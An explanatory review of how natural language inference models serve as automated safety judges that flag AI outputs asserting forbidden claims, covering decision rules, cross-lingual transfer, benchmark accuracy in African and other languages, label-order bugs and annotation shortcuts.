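# Reliability of entailment models used as automated safety judges across languages

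## What an entailment judge does and how it is carried to another language

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Researchers first built NLI models to test how well machines handle meaning, but the models are now also used as automated safety judges. A developer or auditor writes down in advance a statement that an AI system should never assert, called a forbidden claim, and an NLI model acting as the entailment judge checks each of the system's outputs against it. AI systems answer in many languages, but most NLI models learned the task from English examples, so it is an open question whether their verdicts and confidence scores are reliable in other languages.

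### The task and the standard behind it

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise that is taken as given and a hypothesis that is tested against it. A prompt in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the three possible labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction means it is false, and neutral means it might be either.

NLI uses a looser standard of entailment than logic, which requires the hypothesis to hold in every situation in which the premise holds. Under the guidelines to NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a contest of the US standards institute, a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true", assuming common understanding of language and background knowledge. For a safety judge, "most likely" leaves borderline cases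 on which careful readers will differ, and a model may have the background knowledge in English but lack it in another language.

### From three probabilities to a verdict

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) turned NLI into a general-purpose classifier. The text to classify becomes the premise, and each candidate label becomes a hypothesis, such as a sentence stating that the text is about sports. No one has to train a new model for a new label. An entailment judge follows the same recipe with a forbidden claim in place of the label:

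1. The AI system's output goes in as the premise.
2. The forbidden claim goes in as the hypothesis.
3. The model returns three probabilities that sum to one: P(entailment), P(neutral) and P(contradiction).
4. A rule turns the probabilities into a verdict, either "violation" or "pass".

The decision rule used in step 4 can change whether an output is flagged. One rule flags the output if entailment is the most probable label. Another flags it if P(entailment) reaches a threshold, often 0.5. With probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, the first rule flags the output, but the second rule with a threshold of 0.5 does not.

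Another variant ignores the neutral label. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) followed the advice of their model's creators and rescaled the entailment and contradiction probabilities to sum to one, then predicted hate speech if entailment was at least 0.5. If an output is unrelated to the claim, the model might return 0.03 for entailment, 0.96 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. The rescaled entailment score is then 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, so the judge flags an irrelevant text with apparent confidence. Most of what an AI system writes is unrelated to the forbidden claims, so a safety judge works better if it counts neutral as a pass, as *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* did.

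Picking the best of several hypotheses carries the same danger. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used an NLI model to determine which of two responses a written explanation favours, choosing whichever of three hypotheses had the highest entailment probability. When they removed the sentence stating the preference from one example, all three probabilities fell to nearly zero, but the rule still selected a hypothesis.

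### A worked example: aspirin

The forbidden claim throughout is the false statement "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". It comes from *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking medical answers. The statement is false because aspirin can bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver, in children with a viral infection. The table gives eight outputs an AI system might produce, with the label and verdict a good judge should return for each.

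| What the output does | Output | Right label | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim | Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. | Entailment | Violation |
| Paraphrases it | Kids who have caught a virus can take aspirin without any danger. | Entailment | Violation |
| Asserts something broader | Aspirin is safe for everyone, whatever their age or illness. | Entailment | Violation |
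| Asserts it with a reservation | Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, but ask a pharmacist about the dose. | Entailment | Violation |
| Denies it | Aspirin is not safe for children with viral infections. | Contradiction | Pass |
| Quotes it to correct it | Many parents believe that "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". They are wrong: it can cause Reye's syndrome. | Contradiction | Pass |
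| Reports it without comment | One website says that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. | Neutral | Pass |
| Mentions only part of it | Aspirin lowers fever, and viral infections are common in children. | Neutral | Pass |

Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a response is a violation. The paraphrase is a violation even though it has almost no words in common with the claim. The denial differs from the claim by a single "not", and the correction contains the claim word for word, but neither is a violation.

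Readers might disagree on the reservation row, and there is some evidence about how they read such replies. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) used a judge to sort replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese by whether they assert a proposition, assert its opposite, take both sides or take no position. Native readers labelled 100 replies per language with the same categories. Of the 363 replies that both reader and judge labelled decisively, none received opposite labels. All 18 differences were replies that the judge had labelled as taking both sides, typically ones that take a side and add a reservation. The readers counted those as taking the side. A safety judge should do the same, since a parent who reads "safe, but ask about the dose" will believe "safe".

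The order of premise and hypothesis also matters. "Aspirin is safe for everyone" entails the forbidden claim, "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", but the forbidden claim does not entail the broader one. If someone uses the forbidden claim as the premise and the output as the hypothesis, the judge will miss the broader claim. It will also flag harmless fragments such as "some children can take aspirin safely", which the forbidden claim does entail. The mistake is easy to make because checkers for factual support use the output as the hypothesis. In Ji and colleagues' system, the premise is the medical evidence and the hypothesis is a claim extracted from the AI system's answer, because the system checks whether the evidence supports the answer.

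Some evaluators test entailment in both directions. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) does this to check whether a model still gives a fact it was trained to forget. It averages the entailment probability from output to reference answer with the one from reference answer to output, then multiplies by one minus the contradiction probability and by one minus the neutral probability. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler score, the share of outputs labelled as entailing the reference answer. The two-direction score suits short answers that should match a reference, but it works badly for forbidden claims. For example, an output might assert the aspirin claim and then spend three sentences on storage and brands. The probabilities from output to claim might be 0.95 for entailment,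 0.04 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. Entailment in the other direction might be only 0.05, because the claim doesn't cover storage. The combined score is then 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss a clear violation.

The correction is the hardest row. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the underlying problem as a failure to distinguish using words from mentioning them. A person who rebuts misinformation usually has to repeat it, and a classifier that ignores the framing will label the rebuttal as misinformation. In English, Goldzycher and Schneider's NLI model was right on 79.4% of HateCheck, a test set of short constructed posts. It was right on none of the posts that denounce hate speech by quoting or referring to it, and on 33% of those that negate a hateful statement.

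The zero is partly due to the wording of the hypothesis, "That contains hate speech". A post that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it does, read literally, contain some. A forbidden claim about the world, like the aspirin claim, is less open to this reading. Wording explains the 33% on negated statements less well. Goldzycher and Schneider fixed the quotation case by cutting out the quoted text, testing it separately and then testing whether the rest of the post supports it, which raised accuracy on quoting posts to 100%. The fix depends on quotation marks, and it did not improve accuracy on denouncements that refer to hate speech without quoting it.

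Larger models also have trouble telling whether a sentence asserts something as fact, which matters in sentences like "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her". *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments that asked several language models whether statements extracted from sentences were asserted as fact. The models answered correctly about 65% of the time.

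In factual checking, the usual workaround for long responses is to split them into sentences and run the entailment model on each (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024, *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*). This helps a safety judge find a violation deep in a long output, but it also separates false claims from their corrections. For example, "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. That is a dangerous myth." passes as a whole, but its first sentence is a violation when judged alone.

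### Stating a claim and doing harm

An entailment verdict determines only whether the output states the claim. The person who writes the list of forbidden claims has to decide beforehand whether each claim is false and whether stating it does harm. Ji and colleagues show this limit with the aspirin claim. Their NLI checker gave it an entailment probability of 0.93 because the retrieved medical passages did not mention Reye's syndrome. A database of known drug hazards gave the claim a support score of only 0.05, and both scores were needed to reach the right answer.

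Whether a response states a forbidden claim is an imperfect guide to whether it is harmful. A teacher who asks for false statements to use in a quiz may get the aspirin claim, and no child is worse off. "Give your six-year-old aspirin until the flu passes" is harmful but never says that aspirin is safe. A reader may well infer that the writer thinks so, but De Santis and colleagues note that a text can imply more than it entails, so a neutral verdict is defensible here. The practical remedy is to add a second forbidden claim, that parents should give aspirin to children who have a virus. An entailment judge covers only the claims on its list, but that narrowness is also its attraction, because anyone can look up exactly what a flag was supposed to mean.

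### Why evaluators choose a small classifier

An alternative to an entailment model is a prompted judge, a general language model instructed in words to give a verdict. It usually has more world knowledge but costs more. Ji and colleagues trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters to imitate the NLI verdicts of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Together, the three took about 0.3 seconds and cost about $0.0004 per claim, against 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. Many NLI classifiers are far smaller, at a few hundred million parameters. The difference adds up when an evaluation combines thousands of outputs with hundreds of claims and a dozen languages. Kenthapadi and colleagues say that expense makes large-model checks less practical while a system is answering users.

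*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) points out two further advantages of a fixed classifier. It is deterministic, so the same output and claim get the same score every time. It also generates no text, so an instruction hidden in the output cannot make it carry out a task. It can still be attacked, and Datta and colleagues test text optimised to distort NLI scores.

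The trade-off is lower accuracy. Kenthapadi and colleagues report that NLI checks often make mistakes with negation, quantifiers such as "many", and statements about time. Xiang and colleagues compared an NLI score and a GPT-5 judge with human annotators on 50 samples per language. The NLI score matched the human judgments on 88% of English samples, 93% of Chinese and 87% of German, while GPT-5 matched them on 96%, 94% and 94%. The small classifier therefore trailed GPT-5 by 1 percentage point in Chinese, 8 in English and 7 in German, although these gaps are rough estimates because the samples were small.

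### Three routes into another language

*Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to get a classifier to work in a language with no labelled data.

Zero-shot transfer relies on a multilingual model, which is first trained on unlabelled text in many languages. Developers then train it on labelled English pairs and apply it to, say, Hindi, hoping that it represents a Hindi sentence and its English equivalent in similar ways. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the losses in transfer to three causes. A multilingual model tends to be weaker in English than an English-only one, it tends to represent the other language less well than English, and its representations of the two languages may not align.

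In translate-train, developers machine-translate the English training pairs into the target languages and train the multilingual model on the result. The Hindi training text, for example, is then a translation and carries any errors or stiff phrasing the translation system introduced.

Translate-test translates the output into English and then applies an unmodified English judge. This requires no multilingual model, so the judge can be the best English one available. All the losses come from translation. Translation can lose information, as when a dropped "not" turns a denial of the aspirin claim into an assertion of it, and no judge can recover the original meaning. It also produces machine-translated English, which differs in style from the text by English writers that the judge was trained on. Artetxe and colleagues showed that the style problem is largely fixable by training the English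 model on examples translated into other languages and back, which resemble the text it will later judge. On XNLI, a 15-language NLI test set, this raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2%.

Before that work, most researchers regarded translate-test as the weak option. With the repair, it beat both other routes on XNLI, but translate-train did slightly better at rating product reviews, a shallower task. Using translate-test for a safety judge also means translating every output, which reduces the savings that made a small classifier attractive.

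### The language of the claim

In translate-test, the hypothesis must be in English because the judge is an English model. A multilingual judge can check the Hindi output against the aspirin claim in English, in a Hindi translation, or in Hindi written from scratch by a native speaker.

In *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification...*, Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) ran six multilingual NLI models on texts in 18 languages, with hypotheses such as "This person feels joy" either in English or machine-translated into the language of the text. On the corpus that covered all 18 languages, English hypotheses did better throughout, by an average of 0.025 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. On two smaller corpora the difference was slight or absent. The advantage of English is unexpected, since multilingual training sets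 such as XNLI pair Hindi premises only with Hindi hypotheses.

This is decent evidence for leaving the claim in English by default, but it covers only short emotion labels and no natively written claims. Wording alone can also make a bigger difference than that. In Goldzycher and Schneider's English experiments, accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 79.4% depending on how they phrased the hypothesis that a text is hateful. Translating a claim also rewords it, so a drop in accuracy after translation may have little to do with the language.

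Writing the hypotheses in English does not make a judge reliable in a language it handles badly. Mikhailov and colleagues kept their three hypotheses in English for human-written explanations in seven languages. The NLI model identified the writer's preference in 81% to 88% of cases in English, French, Hindi, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but in 56% in Yoruba. In Yoruba, it chose response A for all 13 explanations stating that response B is the best in every respect. Mikhailov and colleagues dropped Yoruba from that part of their analysis, and they could notice the problem only because they had human labels.

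A prompted judge can be given the claim in two languages at once. The judge in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) receives the reference answer in the language of the response and an English version as a cross-check. An NLI classifier takes one hypothesis at a time, so the nearest equivalent is to run it once with each version and decide in advance what to do when the scores disagree.

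### What reliability requires

A reliable judge needs both high sensitivity, the share of true violations it flags, and high specificity, the share of harmless outputs it passes. Overall accuracy is a bad substitute because most outputs have nothing to do with any forbidden claim, so a judge can score well by passing nearly everything. For example, the small models of Ji and colleagues together matched GPT-4.1's label on 87.4% of claims. Their F1 was 95 out of 100 on the neutral label but 53 on entailment, the label a safety judge is meant to find.

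Confidence also has to mean the same thing in each language. If an entailment probability of 0.8 goes with being right four times in five in English but three times in five in Urdu, a single threshold applies two different standards. The match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right is called calibration. Mikhailov and colleagues report figures that suggest how large the problem might be. Their NLI model was about equally accurate on Hindi and Spanish explanations, at 82% and 84%, but its highest entailment probability reached 0.5 on 57% of the Hindi explanations and only 35% of the Spanish ones. The content of the explanations also differed between the languages, so language alone does not explain the gap, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have treated the two very differently.

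Finally, the judge's error rates should not differ by language if it is used to compare languages. Suppose an AI system behaves identically in two languages, stating the aspirin claim in 20 of 1,000 answers in each, and the judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 in both. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 980 harmless answers in one language and 5% in the other, it reports about 28 violations in the first and 67 in the second.

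## Accuracy on parallel test sets

Most evidence on how NLI models perform outside English comes from parallel test sets, which contain the same sentence pairs in several languages. If a model scores 89% in English and 72% in Swahili on such a set, differences in subject matter can't explain the gap, although translation may have made the Swahili pairs harder to judge.

### How researchers built XNLI

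For *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including phone conversations, government documents and a novel. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Four other workers then labelled each pair, and the majority label became the official one. This produced 7,500 English pairs, 2,490 for development and 5,010 for testing, split equally among the three labels.

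Professional translators translated the pairs into 14 other languages, from French and Spanish to Swahili and Urdu. They translated premises and hypotheses separately so that the context of one could not influence the translation of the other, and every translated pair kept its English label. Using the same pairs and labels makes the languages comparable, but translation can change which label is correct. In one Chinese pair, "upright", which follows from "standing", became "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction.

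Conneau and colleagues thought translation rarely changed the correct label. They had two bilingual annotators relabel samples in English and French, and the annotators matched the official label on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. This is good evidence for French but little evidence about Swahili or Urdu, for which good translations are harder to get. The 85% also means some official labels are debatable even in English, so no judge should be expected to score 100%.

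### Scores on XNLI

The best multilingual classifier that Conneau and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 73.7% in English, 58.4% in Urdu and 55.7% in Swahili. XLM-R, a multilingual model that Facebook released in 2019, scored higher in all three languages. Its developers reported zero-shot transfer scores of 88.8% in English, 71.7% in Urdu and 72.0% in Swahili, and an average of 80.1% over the 15 languages.

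Encoders, which are models that read text but don't generate it, have improved modestly since then. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, pretrained one on more than 1,800 languages. Its base version averages 77.1% on XNLI, against 74.6% for XLM-R base. (The 80.1% above belongs to a larger XLM-R.) mmBERT base scores 85.9% in English, 79.6% in German, 74.5% in Arabic and 71.1% in Hindi.

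English scores also understate how much accuracy a smaller model can lose in other languages. The small version of mmBERT is only 0.1 points worse than the base version in English, but it is 3.2 points worse in Hindi and 4.5 points worse in Chinese. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which the small version of mmBERT scored 85.7% in English and 62.7% in Swahili. That 23-point gap is wider than the 2018 classifier's 18 points and the large XLM-R's 17. The three models differ too much in size to show a trend, but there is no sign that the gap has closed. In the same comparison, a model that had not been pretrained on Thai scored 33.9% in that language, about what guessing would give.

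### Languages with less text online

In *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) extended XNLI to languages with far less text on the web. Their dataset, AfriXNLI, has 450 development and 600 test pairs per language. Professional translators translated the pairs into 15 African languages, and the English, French and Swahili versions come from XNLI.

The table shows some of the results. AfroXLMR-76L is an encoder pretrained on every language in the set. Adelani and colleagues then trained it on about 400,000 English NLI pairs. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B are general language models, which they prompted without further training.

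| Language | AfroXLMR-76L | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2% | 89.2% | 67.8% |
| French | 83.3% | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Amharic | 78.5% | 71.8% | 47.0% |
| Hausa | 73.3% | 75.2% | 49.7% |
| Swahili | 73.3% | 71.5% | 57.0% |
| Yoruba | 63.2% | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Ewe | 58.3% | 45.0% | 36.8% |
| Wolof | 51.8% | 52.7% | 36.7% |
| Lingala | 33.3% | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Average of 16 African languages | 65.7% | 64.3% | 42.8% |

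An encoder of about 560 million parameters matched GPT-4o when its pretraining data included the test languages. Both models still scored more than 20 points lower on average across the African languages than in English.

The Lingala scores probably reflect a fault in the data. Every model in the comparison scored at chance (33%), even on Lingala pairs translated back into English. Yet GPT-4o answered 61% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly in Lingala, about the same as in Yoruba, so it can evidently read the language. Labels that no longer match their pairs would produce this pattern, and an evaluator who overlooked that possibility could mistake a data fault for a failure of the judge.

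Translating the test inputs into English (translate-test) lowered average accuracy on African languages from 65.7% to 63.6% for AfroXLMR-76L and from 64.3% to 52.1% for GPT-4o, but raised it from 42.8% to 49.0% for Gemma. Artetxe and colleagues got better results with a judge trained on translated English, and most XNLI languages are easier for translation systems than Ewe or Wolof.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current ones are much stronger. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, on a mix of tasks. All nine did better in English than their average across African languages. Gemini 2.0 did almost as well on topic classification in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but classifying topics is easier than judging entailment.

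Small open models remain poor at NLI when they are only prompted. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 12B, with five worked examples in the prompt, scored 58.1% on AfriXNLI in English and averaged about 41% in the African languages. Further pretraining on African languages left that average almost unchanged and lowered the English score to 54.2%. *AlignX* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B-v0.3 averaged 37.9% on XNLI over nine languages and scored only 43.7% in English.

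Size alone doesn't make a prompted model accurate. In *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*, Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tuned several models on the same mixture of other tasks and tested them on XNLI. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 averaged 42.1%, while the 276-million-parameter encoder mDeBERTa averaged 47.8%. Both scored far below encoders trained on NLI itself. The prompted models also do badly in English, so much of their trouble is with the task or the prompt format. A team that wants a cheap judge is better off with a trained NLI classifier than with a small prompted model of this generation.

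### Classifiers downloaded ready-made

A team that downloads a public NLI classifier may get lower accuracy than the AfroXLMR-76L figures suggest. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested three such classifiers on the 15 African languages of AfriXNLI other than Swahili. A small MiniLM model scored 41.0%, an mDeBERTa model 54.5% and a large XLM-R model 52.3%. AfroXLMR-76L averages about 65% on the same languages.

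The larger XLM-R model was not consistently more accurate than mDeBERTa, which has half as many parameters. XLM-R was 14.5 points more accurate in Amharic but 22 points less accurate in Igbo. Evaluators therefore need to compare candidate judges in each language, because an average across languages doesn't show which model is better in a particular one.

Ogunade also found that some models score well because they have memorized the pairs. Of the 1,050 English pairs in AfriXNLI, 1,047 appear word for word in XNLI, and many public classifiers were trained on parts of XNLI. The mDeBERTa model, which was trained on the development pairs according to its documentation, scored 99.3% on those pairs in Swahili but 74.2% on the Swahili test pairs. The XLM-R model got every English test pair and 97.8% of the Swahili ones right, which suggests that it was trained on the test pairs as well, although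 its documentation doesn't specify which parts of XNLI were used. Testing this model on XNLI before using it as a judge in Swahili would therefore make it seem almost perfect.

A more basic source of error is the order of the labels. Two of Ogunade's classifiers return their scores in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, and the XLM-R model returns them in reverse. Code written for one order runs on the other without an error message but swaps entailment and contradiction. This may explain a low score in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 33.1% accuracy in Swahili for what appears to be the same XLM-R model, where Ogunade reports 97.8%. A nearly perfect classifier with those two labels swapped would be right only on the neutral pairs, which are a third of the test, so its accuracy would be close to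 33.1%. The paper doesn't raise this possibility.

A safety judge with the same error would flag "aspirin is not safe for children with viral infections" and pass the claim that it is safe. The resulting score looks like ordinary weakness in a low-resource language, so the evaluator may never look for a bug. Running a few English pairs with obvious answers through the judge first would expose the error.

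### Pairs generated from logical templates

Researchers can also generate test pairs by rule, which avoids memorised examples and debatable labels. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues presented such a test in *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* at the TRUST-AI workshop in August 2026. They wrote English templates around "all", "some" and "no", and filled the gaps with noun phrases. For example, "all A are B" contradicts "no A are B" as long as some A exist. The wording alone determines the label, so knowledge of the world should not matter.

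They machine-translated the pairs into Arabic, French, German, Hindi and Swahili, then combined every premise language with every hypothesis language. Each of the 36 combinations has 1,000 pairs, split equally among the three labels. The mixed-language combinations are particularly relevant to safety judges, which often compare a Hindi or Swahili output with an English claim. XNLI would allow the same test, but Conneau and colleagues didn't run it.

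Most of the six prompted language models tested did little better than guessing, which would give 33%. Fanar-9B scored highest, at 65% when the premise and hypothesis were both in English. Phi-4 scored 43% in English, while Llama-3-8B stayed near 30% in every language. Gemma-7B scored well below the guessing rate, at 17% in English and 14% in German.

In mixed pairs, Fanar-9B's accuracy ranged from 41.3% with Swahili premises and German hypotheses to 67.0% with German premises and French hypotheses. With Swahili premises, it scored 54.1% on French hypotheses and 48.8% on English ones. Sampling error on 1,000 pairs is about three points either way, so the hypothesis language made a difference, but English was not the best choice for Swahili premises. Changes between language pairs are hard to interpret for the weaker models. Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that apparent gains from mixing languages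 may come from a model's preference for certain labels or from simpler translations.

The study has clear limits as evidence about entailment judges. It includes no trained NLI classifier. The paper prints no confusion matrices and counts answers that don't fit one of the three labels as wrong, so Gemma's 17% could reflect bad reasoning or badly formatted answers. The translations are another weak point, because the label depends on small words such as "all" and "no". Abdaljalil and colleagues checked them with a measure of overall similarity in meaning, which ranged from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.91 for French, but a sentence can score high even if one quantifier is wrong.

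Even a perfect score on templates would leave most of a safety judge's work untested. These templates contain no paraphrases, reservations, reported claims or quotations followed by a correction, and their labels follow strict logic rather than the looser standard of an ordinary reader. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't handle "all" and "no" in Hindi will probably fail on harder cases.

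### What three-class accuracy hides

These results all measure accuracy over three labels, which is a poor measure of how well a judge decides whether to flag or pass a pair, as the invented example below shows. In the example, each judge labels the same 900 pairs, 300 with each correct label, and flags a pair if it chooses entailment.

| Right label | Judge A: entailment | Judge A: neutral | Judge A: contradiction | Judge B: entailment | Judge B: neutral | Judge B: contradiction |
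|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 285 | 10 | 5 | 180 | 110 | 10 |
| Neutral | 75 | 195 | 30 | 10 | 275 | 15 |
| Contradiction | 15 | 45 | 240 | 5 | 30 | 265 |

Each judge labels 720 of the 900 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Judge A misses 15 of the 300 entailments (5%), while Judge B misses 120 (40%). But Judge A wrongly flags 90 of the 600 other pairs (15%), while Judge B wrongly flags 15 (2.5%). Judge A's other 75 errors confuse neutral with contradiction, which doesn't matter for safety because the output passes either way.

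A judge can have the same accuracy in two languages but make different errors. It might score 70% in both Hindi and Turkish but miss many more violations in Turkish. On a test set with equal numbers of the three labels, a judge that flags everything by always answering "entailment" gets the same 33% accuracy as one that flags nothing by always answering "neutral".

Equal shares of the labels are also unrealistic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs state a forbidden claim and the error rates from the table still hold. Judge A would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 1,485 harmless outputs. Judge B would catch 60 and wrongly flag about 250. Real false-alarm rates may well be lower, because crowd workers wrote XNLI's neutral hypotheses to go with their premises, and unrelated outputs should be easier to judge correctly. Accuracy can also overstate a judge's ability, since a model can guess some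 labels from the hypothesis alone. Translation can shift scores too, by changing the wording of a pair.

Publishing the full confusion matrix for each language would solve part of the problem without extra testing, but the estimates would still be rough for the languages where they matter most. AfriXNLI has only 200 entailment test pairs per language, so if a judge correctly identifies 65% of them, its true sensitivity on similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 72%.

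## Probes for shortcuts learned from annotated data

Part of a high XNLI score can come from the way people wrote the test pairs. Crowd workers wrote XNLI's hypotheses using the same procedure as for MultiNLI, an older English set of 433,000 pairs that many NLI models learned from. Workers who have to invent a false sentence about a given text soon fall into habits, such as adding "not". Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact if it lets a model guess the label without doing the inference. A model that learned these shortcuts from English data may also use them in other languages, and a safety judge that uses them will make errors on predictable kinds of outputs and claims.

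### Cues in crowd-written hypotheses

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced these habits in MultiNLI and in SNLI, a set of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. For an entailed hypothesis, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a plausible detail that the caption didn't settle, such as a purpose or the adjective "tall". For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or said that the people in the photo were asleep. Some habits may come from the instructions, which gave "animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field.

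Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how well the annotators' habits predict the label. Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Theirs was right on 67% of SNLI and on 52% to 54% of MultiNLI, depending on the test set.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model that read only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six. The biggest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote, but cues also appeared in a dataset generated automatically from annotations for another task. On that dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published model that read both texts scored 80.6%.

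To test whether ordinary NLI models rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 73% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored about 87% and 64%. Hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too, but the gap is large enough to make the overall score a poor guide to performance on text without the cues.

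Language models leave even stronger cues than crowd workers do. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT then scored 86% to 96% on the machine-written hypotheses, against 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 was especially repetitive and used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on human ones, so GPT-4 seems to exaggerate the habits of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak conclude that datasets written by language models need thorough quality control. A team that asks a language model to draft training pairs or a list of forbidden claims should expect these habits in the result.

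### Bias attached to individual claims

Hypothesis cues are a bigger problem in a safety evaluation than in an NLI test. An NLI test set contains thousands of different hypotheses, so errors in different directions partly cancel out. A safety evaluation compares thousands of outputs with the same short list of claims, so if the wording of a claim shifts the score, it does so for every output.

A simple model makes the effect concrete. Suppose the wording of a claim adds a fixed amount, b, to the log-odds of entailment, ln(p/(1 − p)), whatever the output says:

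log-odds of entailment = evidence from the output + b

Suppose an output's content alone would give a probability of 0.60, or log-odds of about 0.41. If b is −1, as it might be for a claim containing "never", the probability falls to 0.36 and the output passes at a threshold of 0.5. If b is +1, as it might be for a vague claim about "some people", the probability rises to 0.80 and the judge flags the output. Real classifiers don't simply add up evidence like this, but the error should be in the same direction.

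A judge with this bias would tend to miss outputs that assert "vaccines never prevent measles" and to wrongly flag outputs as asserting "some people can cure cancer with herbs". An evaluator who compared the two counts might conclude that the AI system asserts one falsehood more often than the other, when the counts differ only because of how the claims are worded.

Translating the claims adds another problem, because b may change with the wording in each language. Two sets of outputs with the same content could then produce different violation rates. Using the English claim everywhere keeps the wording constant, which is another reason to default to English, as Bareiß and colleagues' emotion experiments also support. The bias remains, but it is more likely to be similar across languages.

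Evaluators can check whether a claim's wording alone raises its entailment score by running the claim against a few hundred unrelated outputs in each language. All the scores should be close to zero, so a claim that scores well above the others has a wording problem. Checking whether the wording lowers the score takes more work because it requires outputs that assert the claim.

Developers can also try to remove the cues during training. The method in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model already answers confidently. Dropping this step lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This difference is weaker evidence about whether the method works than results from purpose-built probes would be, because the SNLI test set has the same cues as the training data and a model can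 score higher by using them.

### Shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test whether models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is made of words from the premise. They generated 30,000 pairs from templates, half entailed and half not. In every pair, all the important words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. For example, "the doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer saw the doctor".

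BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On the HANS pairs that were not entailed, where guessing would give 50%, it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on how the premise and hypothesis overlapped. It nearly always answered "entailment". Three linguists averaged 97%, so the pairs are not unreasonably hard. BERT likely learned to associate overlap with entailment from its training data. Among MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled entailment and only 261 with another label.

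The shortcut is a particular problem for outputs that quote or report a forbidden claim, because the claim appears in them as a complete clause. BERT was right on only 22% of pairs like "the tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which doesn't entail that the lawyer saw the banker. On sentences that began with words such as "probably", it was right 8% of the time. A judge with the same weakness would flag a neutral report that a website says aspirin is safe for children with a virus, and would treat a claim qualified by "probably" as a plain assertion.

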